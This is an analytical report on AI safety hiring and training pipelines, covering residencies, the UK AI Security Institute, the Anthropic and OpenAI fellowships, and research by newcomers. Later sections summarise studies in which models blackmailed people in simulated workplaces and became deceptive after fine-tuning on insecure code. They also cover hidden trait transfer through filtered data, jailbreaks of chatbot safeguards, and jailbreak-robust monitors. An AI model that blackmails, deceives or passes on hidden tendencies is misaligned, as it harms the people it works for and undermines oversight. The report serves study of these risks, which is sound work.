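Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency to give generalists experience and a record that employers could judge. The first round ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, housing, travel and a project budget. They spent the first few weeks proposing projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out one project with advice from experienced staff. Some could continue for another three months.

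*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the first group's work. Matt Handzel served as chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting an organisation, and spent most of his time recruiting for it. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, many of whom had learned to manage by trial and error, and began testing management workshops. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory where organisations can share information about applicants who consent. It is similar to the exchange of strong rejected applicants that Żurek had suggested, and MATS, Constellation and Kairos were testing it.

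Kairos and Constellation hoped to place a majority of job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, so a fair test isn't possible before August 2027. They haven't published any placement figures yet. The chief-of-staff projects show that some leaders will give important work to people without a long track record while someone else pays them, but it is less clear that those leaders would pay them themselves.

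Many of the other projects aimed to recruit or train more newcomers, through university groups, a boot camp and a weekend for 40 leading debaters. These may be useful, but they could add more applicants than experienced staff. One exception was the Lateral Workshop, which two residents organised for September to help mid-career and senior professionals enter the field. It offered three funded days, which are easier to fit around a job and a family than three months in Berkeley.

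### Experienced professionals trying to enter

*AI safety is maturing* drew on interviews with employers. For a second article in 2026, the same interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen of them called the move the most complicated career change they had attempted.

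One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Nine candidates didn't know which signs of ability or commitment employers cared about. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning to assess the candidate's profession. Most candidates had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and networking, and seven felt they could not keep this up.

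Five people on the hiring side described screening for values with questions about which events or programmes a candidate had attended and whether they knew the field's vocabulary. A committed outsider could easily fail these questions. In a comment on the study, someone with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

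Employers also had difficulty hiring. One received 670 applications for a special projects post. Others met applicants who had probably used AI tools to match their CVs to the advertisement and couldn't discuss the experience listed on them. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and working carefully.

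Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage, which seems to conflict with the claim that only zero to five qualify. Perhaps most of the 20 would have failed a work trial, or perhaps this employer required less knowledge of AI safety. But a trial can also reject qualified people if it tests the wrong skills, and one candidate took a test built around different skills from those in the job description.

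The study probably exaggerates the average entrant's difficulties. Most of the professionals came through contacts made after the first article, which was about how hard it is to get into the field, so frustrated people had more reason to respond. The interviewers were changing careers themselves and acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a problem. They also didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking.

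Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, gives a similar account. She is a freelance web designer who spent six months volunteering for two AI safety organisations, taking courses and going to events. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who did get a full-time role. They had been a school principal in Abu Dhabi for ten years, then worked in evaluation and consulting before moving into AI safety.

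A reader of Marais's post who worked in communications argued that if demand for generalists were so great, nobody would need to work unpaid for months to get a job. The reader thought the field should say instead that it lacked highly skilled generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, agreed that skill was the issue but didn't know how to advertise for it. The word "senior" might put off talented young people, and asking for experience in the same job would exclude people who could learn it. Referrals worked, but relying on them would limit him to his own circle.

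Short paid contracts would help with this. Another reader suggested hiring outsiders for a defined task, such as writing a communications strategy or improving a recruitment process. The organisation would get something useful even if it didn't keep the person, and the candidate would have work to show other employers. Such contracts seem a better first step for experienced people than more volunteering, because they don't limit entry to those who can afford to work unpaid.

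### Organisers from other movements

Żurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. When a reader of her review questioned this, she replied that such people existed but employers had no obvious place to find them. She knew of no community that brought together field-builders from different causes, and their job titles rarely mentioned field-building.

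Another reader still found the claim astonishing. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is 130 years old and has about 4 million members, with chapters in every state. The reader estimated that labour, religious, health and voter registration movements also have tens of thousands of organisers, and many of their networks are on LinkedIn. The reader suspected that AI safety employers were looking in the wrong places. If so, the shortage is partly due to how they search, and recruiters could look for membership directors or volunteer coordinators and approach the organisations that employ them.

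The harder issue is how quickly an outsider can learn enough about AI safety. Several employers in the first set of interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in only weeks. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to handle relations with institutions, and reported that the hire learned the essentials in weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A former head of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that this was typical. In that person's experience, learning a summary of the field's competing views is very different from understanding them, and someone who never understood them would be hard to promote beyond a specialist role.

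How soon an outsider becomes useful probably depends on the job. An experienced organiser from another movement could quickly help student groups recruit members or train volunteers, but would need much longer to learn to choose between research proposals. Employers could look for suitable outsiders by advertising through other movements' networks and giving those applicants the same work trials as insiders. Until some employers try this, they have little basis for saying that suitable outsiders don't exist.

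### Ryan Kidd's argument about founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that too few capable people start organisations because the field rewards research more. Researchers tend to get higher status, better pay and easier access to shared offices and senior advisers. He also thought that the people most likely to worry about AI were often more cautious than those who start companies. Potential founders therefore become researchers or leave for other industries, and the field has fewer organisations that can employ researchers and generalists. Kidd wanted careers advisers and podcasts to give founders more attention, and funders to invite proposals for new organisations.

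An executive at Redwood Research partly agreed, saying that people undervalued work that helps others do research and that MATS had more trouble hiring as a result. Another reader noted that if an ordinary employee hadn't taken a job, someone nearly as good usually would have, whereas an organisation might not exist without its founder. This comparison can overstate a founder's contribution, because the same money and staff might have gone to a different project.

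Neel Nanda replied that founding an AI safety organisation was very hard and that he generally recommended it only after some experience in the field. Founders constantly have to decide what is worth doing, without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He struggled to name a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Habryka also wanted more organisations, but only from people with good strategic judgement, which he thought they should demonstrate by writing publicly or develop under a mentor. He feared that young founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies and calling it safety work.

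Kidd accepted that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but thought people could learn to run training programmes or advocacy groups by doing it. He reminded Nanda that MATS had first approached him when he had few papers and little mentoring experience. Taking a chance on Nanda worked out well, but a poor founder can take up a whole staff's time for years, whereas a poor mentor affects a few fellows for a few months. Nanda's caution is more convincing for research organisations, where a wrong choice of problem can waste everyone's work. For an events or recruitment organisation, an experienced manager working with someone who knows AI safety may be enough.

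Neither side had data on whether founders were scarce. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage, and knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had published a complaint about one. She guessed that people started at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year. McAleese's lists include 26 that began in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Kidd himself said that about 10% of MATS alumni had founded something, and that the incubator Catalyze Impact had received a great many applications from researchers. Plenty of people seem willing to start organisations, but these figures don't measure how many would do it well.

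### The growth of Kairos

Kairos began in mid-2024 by supporting university groups, and later took over SPAR. It had only three staff in January 2026. Later that year, it announced that it had grown to 12 and planned to reach 18 by December, after Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years. It was hiring for ten roles.

With 18 staff, Kairos would have about $1.4 million a year per employee. Even if it paid everyone $270,000, the highest salary it advertised, salaries would use only a fifth of the money. Most of the rest would presumably go to programmes, so a few good generalists would determine how well Kairos used a very large grant. The pay also weakens one of Kidd's complaints. Kairos offered generalists $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is not a low-status salary for a non-profit.

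Kairos's SPAR programme received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, which implies an acceptance rate of a little under 10%, about half the rate an applicant had reported for autumn 2025. Kairos said that many of the extra applications were poor, though the number of good ones had also risen, and that it had to automate more of its screening.

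Kairos traced about 80 former participants in its programmes to full-time jobs at organisations it considered central to AI safety. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked the results. Kairos believed it had been the main influence on a large fraction of them, but it had no comparison group. It also said its most promising participants now took 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, rather than the 1 to 3 years it had once expected. In its SPAR programme, these might be the top tenth of participants, so the figure is weak evidence of how long an ordinary newcomer takes.

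Kairos plans to open an incubator called Kairos Labs in early 2027, mainly for non-technical projects whose founders already know the field well. If Kairos reports how many suitable founders it turns away and how many places it can't fill, outsiders will have some evidence on whether the field is short of founders or of support for them.

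## Hiring by the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies

The British government and the leading AI companies can hire researchers without waiting for grants and offer them early access to new AI models, which few non-profits have. The UK AI Security Institute grew from one researcher to more than 100 technical staff in about three years, and Anthropic has taken on more than 200 temporary fellows since early 2025. Growth on that scale requires experienced people to lead and supervise the work, and most of them already had jobs elsewhere.

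### From one researcher to more than 100

The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised it an initial £100 million and the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Hogarth, a technology investor, reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025.

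When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who knew the most advanced AI systems. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the research team's years of experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the total had passed 50 after 11 weeks, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and elsewhere.

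| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| 2026 | over 100 | not given |

If the 168 years of experience belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged more than seven years each, so the early institute was hiring people who could already supervise others. But a total can make a team look more experienced than most of its members are, because one professor with 20 years counts as much as ten people with two years each.

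*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* reported over 30 in May, but there seems to be no public figure for December, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute met its target. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director, said the team had grown but not by how much. An increase from 30 researchers in May 2024 to 100 two years later would be growth of about 80% a year, far above the 16% to 26% that seems likely for technical work in the field as a whole.

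The 2026 figure is approximate. The AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express, reports roughly 100 employees in total.

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allots it £240 million, or £60 million a year if that sum covers the four financial years from 2026/27. In October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the government promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's American counterpart expected about $10 million for 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's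 yearly budget.

### Pay, access and vetting

Persuading leading researchers to work for the government was the hardest part of building the Frontier AI Taskforce. In October 2023, the taskforce wrote that it couldn't compete for them on pay but could compete on its mission (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

The AI Security Institute's pay is still unusual for the civil service. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement from 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. These figures combine an ordinary salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, with a pension contribution worth about £21,600 more. These posts are outside the government's pay framework for other digital jobs.

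The salary ceiling seems to come from pay rules more than from a lack of money. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate with full pension contributions would cost the institute about £17 million a year, a quarter of its budget. An extra £120 million could pay for more posts, computing and outside work, but it won't make job offers more competitive unless the government also raises the pay scale. The maximum was already £145,000 in an earlier advertisement, preserved by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*.

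Public bodies without such an exemption struggle more. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that 70% of the bodies it surveyed had difficulty attracting and keeping people with AI skills, according to ITPro's *Outdated IT infrastructure could hamper public sector AI plans*. A parliamentary committee highlighted that half of the government's digital and data recruitment campaigns had failed, Information Security Buzz reports. Neither finding is about the institute. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and wanted the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, Research Professional News reported. There seems to be no published audit of the institute's hiring, so the account of how it grew comes mostly from its own leaders.

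The UK AI Security Institute's position in government is credited with helping it recruit. Staff can test models before release and brief the Prime Minister's office on what they find, and they have priority access to public supercomputers. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads the team that tries to break AI models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The institute is willing to let people as young as Davies manage others, which many AI safety employers hesitate to do.

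The taskforce also borrowed staff from other organisations. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partner organisations, some of which helped build its tests. Well-known recruits made it easier to find others. In July 2023 a candidate told Hogarth's team that it might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a prominent alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. Seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving was joining, and invited readers who wanted to work with him to apply.

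Government rules also limited the institute. Despite the promise of delegated authority, the taskforce came under the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of its department. Recruits must pass a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. One earlier advertisement asked for a higher clearance that requires at least two years' residence in Britain. Another advertised a job on chemical and biological risks, with vetting that IT Jobs Watch describes as largely restricted to UK nationals. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality for other roles, and in 2024 it announced a San Francisco office partly to recruit more widely.

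### Where its leaders came from

The senior people whom the institute announced in its first nine months came mostly from companies and universities.

| Recruit | Announced | Came from | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | Oxford | kept his university post |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | Cambridge | returned to academia and advocacy by February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI | became chief technology officer |
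| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | stepped back by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind | became chief scientist |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | Oxford | became research director |

Of the six, only Chowdhury came from a non-profit. Some of the junior and mid-level researchers came from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, also non-profits, but the institute hasn't said how many. Its senior hiring, at least, moved experienced people from AI companies to a public body that shares much of its research and software.

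Some recruits didn't stay long. Krueger and Chowdhury reduced their involvement within months, though both had kept some outside work throughout. Irving's case matters more for supervision, because he had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He now leads Resolution, which Coefficient Giving is funding, and so has moved from a company to the government to a philanthropically funded group within three years. Philanthropic funders can evidently win back a senior researcher by offering a whole organisation to lead, but few people will ever get such an offer.

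### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds researchers who stay in their current jobs. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. Outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which should limit OpenAI's influence over who got grants.

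Applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. Staff checked each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Sixty projects received money, about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The success rate for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants was 2%.

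Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, which is about 24 times the Long-Term Future Fund's old median grant. Grants this large were mainly useful to people with an established group or an employer able to manage the money. Some grantees also received free computing, for which the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon credits.

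Nobody has published how many recipients were new to alignment. The AI Security Institute had invited applications from both specialists and people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. Two of the three projects it chose to describe come from people best known for other work. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, the physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. The third project is from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. These three are showpieces, so the share of newcomers among all 60 may be different.

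Established professors are especially valuable newcomers because they add to the field's supply of supervisors. Someone like Bergemann already knows how to choose questions and guide students, and mainly needs to learn what alignment researchers have tried. The institute can provide a researcher to discuss ideas throughout the project. If each of the 60 projects used an hour of that help every fortnight, the institute would have to supply 30 hours a week, less than one full-time post. Training 60 supervisors from scratch would take far more time.

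That gain depends on the professors continuing after their grants end. When the AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said the next round would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A doctoral student in alignment needs several years of funding, so taking one on is riskier for a professor when a second round is uncertain.

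### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its fellowship in December 2024, arguing that the field needed a broader pool of researchers and that many able people didn't know how to move into it. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outsiders in the previous year. The first round offered 10 to 15 people six months of full-time research. Fellows were not employees and worked with public models, but they met weekly with Anthropic staff to discuss research and, according to Anthropic, shared a budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data and other costs.

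Anthropic's fellowships now last four months, and the company runs several cohorts a year from workspaces in Berkeley and London. Mentors propose projects, fellows choose among them, and mentors and fellows settle the details together. The computing budget alone has risen to about $15,000 a month. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Anthropic says it cares most about whether someone can do research. There seems to be no public acceptance rate.

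Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the pay for the autumn 2026 cohort. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000. At $1.33 to the pound, this is slightly more than the UK institute's top salary before pension. MATS's summer 2026 stipend works out at $1,250 to $1,500 a week, plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's pay makes it easier for someone with a family or a good job to try AI safety. It also removes low pay as a filter, which Ryan Kidd had defended at MATS.

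Anthropic's claims about its fellows' results have changed as the programme has grown. It told applicants for the round that closed in January 2026 that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for students, attributes the same 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts". By autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that the programme had had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and that over 65% of them had published work from their fellowship.

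The fall from 80% to 65% may have little to do with the quality of the fellows. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and "produced papers" could include unpublished drafts. If the 80% describes only the first cohort, as Built In reports, it covers between 8 and 15 people. As at MATS, the selection of fellows may explain much of their output.

Anthropic also says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety. If that rate applied to all 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined. Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, which the company called too low. Even if the true number is much larger, the fellowship must be one of the main ways into Anthropic's safety work. The company says it helped many more fellows take safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number.

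### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's programme is newer and has no results yet. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priorities include ways to test models for safety, oversee AI agents and prevent serious misuse. Applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI promised answers by 25 July, so applicants could wait up to 12 weeks.

Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They can work remotely or alongside other fellows at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI provides a monthly stipend, computing support and credits for using its models, but the announcement doesn't give the amounts. The company puts research ability ahead of particular qualifications and requires references.

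OpenAI gives fellows no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and publicly available services. Fellows therefore can't do some of the research that only a company can do, such as studying how a model changes during training. But they can continue the same project after leaving, and other researchers can check it without the company's permission.

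### Whether companies add supervisors

The fellowships let people outside the companies learn from senior researchers they would otherwise rarely meet. Two hundred Anthropic fellows working full-time for four months each, spread over the roughly 21 months since early 2025, average about 38 at a time. If a supervisor can train three juniors at once, as in the simple model used earlier, the fellows would need about 13 supervisors. The true number may be smaller, since mentoring takes less time than managing an employee.

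If Anthropic had hired 13 people who would each have trained three newcomers at a non-profit or university, the fellowship would only replace the training places lost. Anthropic would still add to the total if those 13 also trained its own junior staff. There seems to be no public count of senior researchers moving from non-profits to companies, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has increased or reduced the number of training places overall.

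A researcher's move from a small non-profit to Anthropic could reduce the number of newcomers the field can train, even if the researcher supervises just as many people in the new job. A non-profit with 15 staff may have only one person able to manage newcomers, and losing that person could halt its hiring for a year. Anthropic has a much larger safety team and could probably replace the same person from within.

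Non-profits can't easily outbid AI companies. Anthropic pays its fellows, who may never have published a paper, at about the same rate as Kairos offers its best-paid generalists. Anthropic also sees each fellow work for four months before deciding whom to hire, and other employers told MATS they wanted this kind of evidence. Most fellows don't join Anthropic, so other organisations gain trained candidates, but Anthropic gets first choice.

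Judging by its early leaders, the UK institute has taken fewer supervisors from non-profits than AI companies have. It has also used part-time posts and secondments, which companies could copy. An Anthropic researcher who spent one day a week at a small non-profit could give its junior staff more guidance than many fellows get, though Anthropic would lose a fifth of that person's time.

### Whom company safety work serves

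The strongest argument for safety work inside companies is that its results can protect people immediately. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to quickly block a whole class of new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says the method was a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it uses for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. An academic might have invented the same method, but only Anthropic could deploy it across its products.

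Outside testing also depends on AI companies' own staff, who must understand an attack before they can fix the weakness it exposes. The UK institute's staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how. Davies said that companies try to fix such problems and report back.

Critics can point to the same jailbreak method as evidence that a safety researcher may help a company move faster, since better safeguards allow it to release a more capable model. Fellows choose from projects that staff propose and that fit Anthropic's priorities, so few are likely to study whether the company should slow down. Anthropic had earlier described the programme's purpose as accelerating AI safety research, but the University of Chicago's notice describes it as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". Oliver Habryka goes further, objecting that company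 jobs push researchers to play down the risks.

Some of the fellows' work is hard to explain as serving Anthropic's interests. In one project, they placed 16 models in simulated workplaces and found harmful behaviour, including blackmail, in models from several companies. Fellows have also released tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer, which Anthropic's competitors and critics can use. The criticism is more convincing about the questions that company researchers don't study. A company has good reason to pay for stronger safeguards but much less reason to pay for evidence that nobody should build its next model. Governments and philanthropic funders will probably have to support that research, and they need experienced people to lead it.

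A company can also withdraw its supervision quickly. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, outside researchers kept their grants but lost the group that had chosen the research topics. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic, so the field kept an experienced supervisor, but he no longer supervised OpenAI's remaining junior staff. OpenAI's current fellows could also lose their supervision if the company reassigns their mentors before February, although a fellow who uses only public models could finish the project with an outside supervisor.

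## The quality of newcomers' research

People in AI safety may call research good because it is sound, influential or useful. Research is sound if its methods support its conclusions, so that another team repeating the work would get the same result. It is influential if other researchers build on it, and useful if it makes serious harm from AI less likely. A careful study of a trivial question is sound but not useful, and a flawed paper can influence dozens of others before anyone notices the flaw.

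Paper and citation counts mainly measure influence. A citation shows that another researcher knew of the work, but people also cite papers to dispute them. Conference reviewers look at methods, so an accepted paper is more likely to be sound. But they seldom rerun the experiments, and they don't ask whether the result lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Some useful work, such as a company's fix to its own model, never becomes a paper.

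### What fellows publish

In 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni about their publications as well as their jobs. The table covers the 106 respondents from the summer 2023 cohort onwards, and counts people who stayed for the extension under their original cohort.

| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Published at a leading conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
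| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 106 | 68 (64%) | 35 (33%) |

The low figures for summer 2025 are weak evidence about quality, because those fellows answered during the programme or soon after it. Among the 73 respondents from earlier cohorts, 77% had published something and 40% had a paper at a leading conference. Successful alumni were overrepresented in the survey, which probably inflates these rates, but MATS also counted every missing answer as a "no", which lowers them. The survey's publication rates don't seem much too high for the summer 2024 cohort. They were 64% for people who did only the main programme and 83% for those who did the extension, while MATS's separate analysis of publications found 62% and 94%.

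Even accurate rates would show only that most fellows finish something. There seems to be no public count of citations to fellows' papers at MATS or any other programme, and no programme has published a check of how many results hold up.

The closest thing to an independent survey of the field's output is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which the research group Arb Research produced with money from Coefficient Giving. For the year to 30 November 2025, the reviewers went through alignment papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Their list includes 57 outputs on attacking models or provoking bad behaviour, 44 on sparse autoencoders (a method for finding interpretable features in a model), 34 on testing what models can do, and 10 on agent foundations (mathematical work on what goals and agency are).

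The review sorts work by topic rather than by the author's experience, so it can't show how much came from newcomers. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admitted that they mostly captured problems people can already write papers about. AE Studio, one of the organisations reviewed, complained that the titles of its three listed outputs looked as if a language model had invented them, although the links were correct. The counts are a reasonable guide to which topics were popular, but they don't measure the quality of the research.

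### Emergent misalignment

Two findings from 2025, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, show that junior researchers with an experienced supervisor can produce influential work. Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, is the last author of both papers, usually the supervisor's position. Jan Betley, first author of the emergent misalignment paper, already worked in Evans's group. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who led the subliminal learning paper, were Anthropic fellows, so that paper is better evidence of what fellowships produce. However, fellows aren't always new to the field, and an author list doesn't show who had the idea.

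Betley and colleagues further trained finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models produced insecure code but also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when given general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming.

The team ran comparisons that rule out some simpler explanations. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so extra training alone wasn't enough. Training on insecure code presented as educational didn't produce it either, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. A more likely cause is what the answers imply about the assistant, since helping a student study a security flaw is very different from slipping one into somebody's program.

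*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misaligned behaviour on all six of its tests. The rate rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and by 13.4 on a general test of alignment. It then trained 12 open models, twice each. Only two of them, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did once. So the original finding holds for GPT-4o but not for language models in general.

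Its influence is easier to establish, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment within the year and describes it as a new agenda. Its usefulness depends on what AI companies do with it. *AI in 2025*, an editorial by one of the reviewers, calls the effect a massive security hole but also good news. If a model links one kind of bad behaviour with others, training it to behave well in one respect might improve it in others. In one possible example from the editorial, training a model to be honest about silly mistakes made it more honest about hidden objectives.

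### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the procedure while repeating it:

1. Researchers take a model and instruct it to love cats. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as a sequence of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to cats.
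3. They train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. In the 2026 repetition there were 10,000 of them.
4. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often its answers express the preference.

A student model trained only on numbers sometimes picks up its teacher's preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that one student answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in an open Qwen model. Their filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data for breaking the required format, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

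The original explanation was that teacher and student began from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher. They also found no transfer between models with different starting weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and design, and found that the effect does not require any of these to match.

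Other researchers also disagreed about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found the effect without that technique. Another explanation is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. There is also evidence that most of the effect comes from a few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things.

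*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the research beyond text and, with these papers, brings the number of follow-ups between June and November 2026 to at least five, so subliminal learning has been very influential. The effect has held up in repeated tests, but the first explanation now looks incomplete, which is normal for a surprising result and not a sign of careless work.

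The practical value is less clear. AI companies train models partly on text from other models, so a filter for harmful content might miss a harmful tendency. *AI in 2025* also raises the possibility that a model grading a copy of itself might respond to signals people can't see. Both dangers remain speculative. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* offers some reassurance. When models trained one another over several generations, seven traits usually faded or stayed the same. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which might alert developers.

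Two successes can't show how well newcomers usually do. They were easy to notice because they succeeded, and Evans supervised both. Fellows with a less experienced mentor might have missed the results or stopped investigating at the first odd answer.

### The rush to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a better test of whether many people crowd into one accessible method. A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can name, such as "French text" or "a request for something illegal". Training tries to minimise:

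Loss = reconstruction error + λ × activity of the features

The first term is small when the features reproduce the original activity accurately. The second is small when few features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. Neither term measures whether the features are true to the model or useful, so researchers have to check that separately.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did such a check. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including those with an added jailbreak. Their training set had 4,046 examples. The most important test used 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training, because a safety monitor has to cope with new attacks.

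The autoencoder was compared with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's activity indicates harmful intent. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new attacks. A detector that used a single feature from the autoencoder failed even on the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder seems to discard relevant information.

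The team gave lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still expected them to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. Their features had helped the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have relied on. The team removed these differences before the comparison, and acknowledged that this may have helped the linear probes. It also warned that it is hard to tell whether a flaw is fundamental or fixable.

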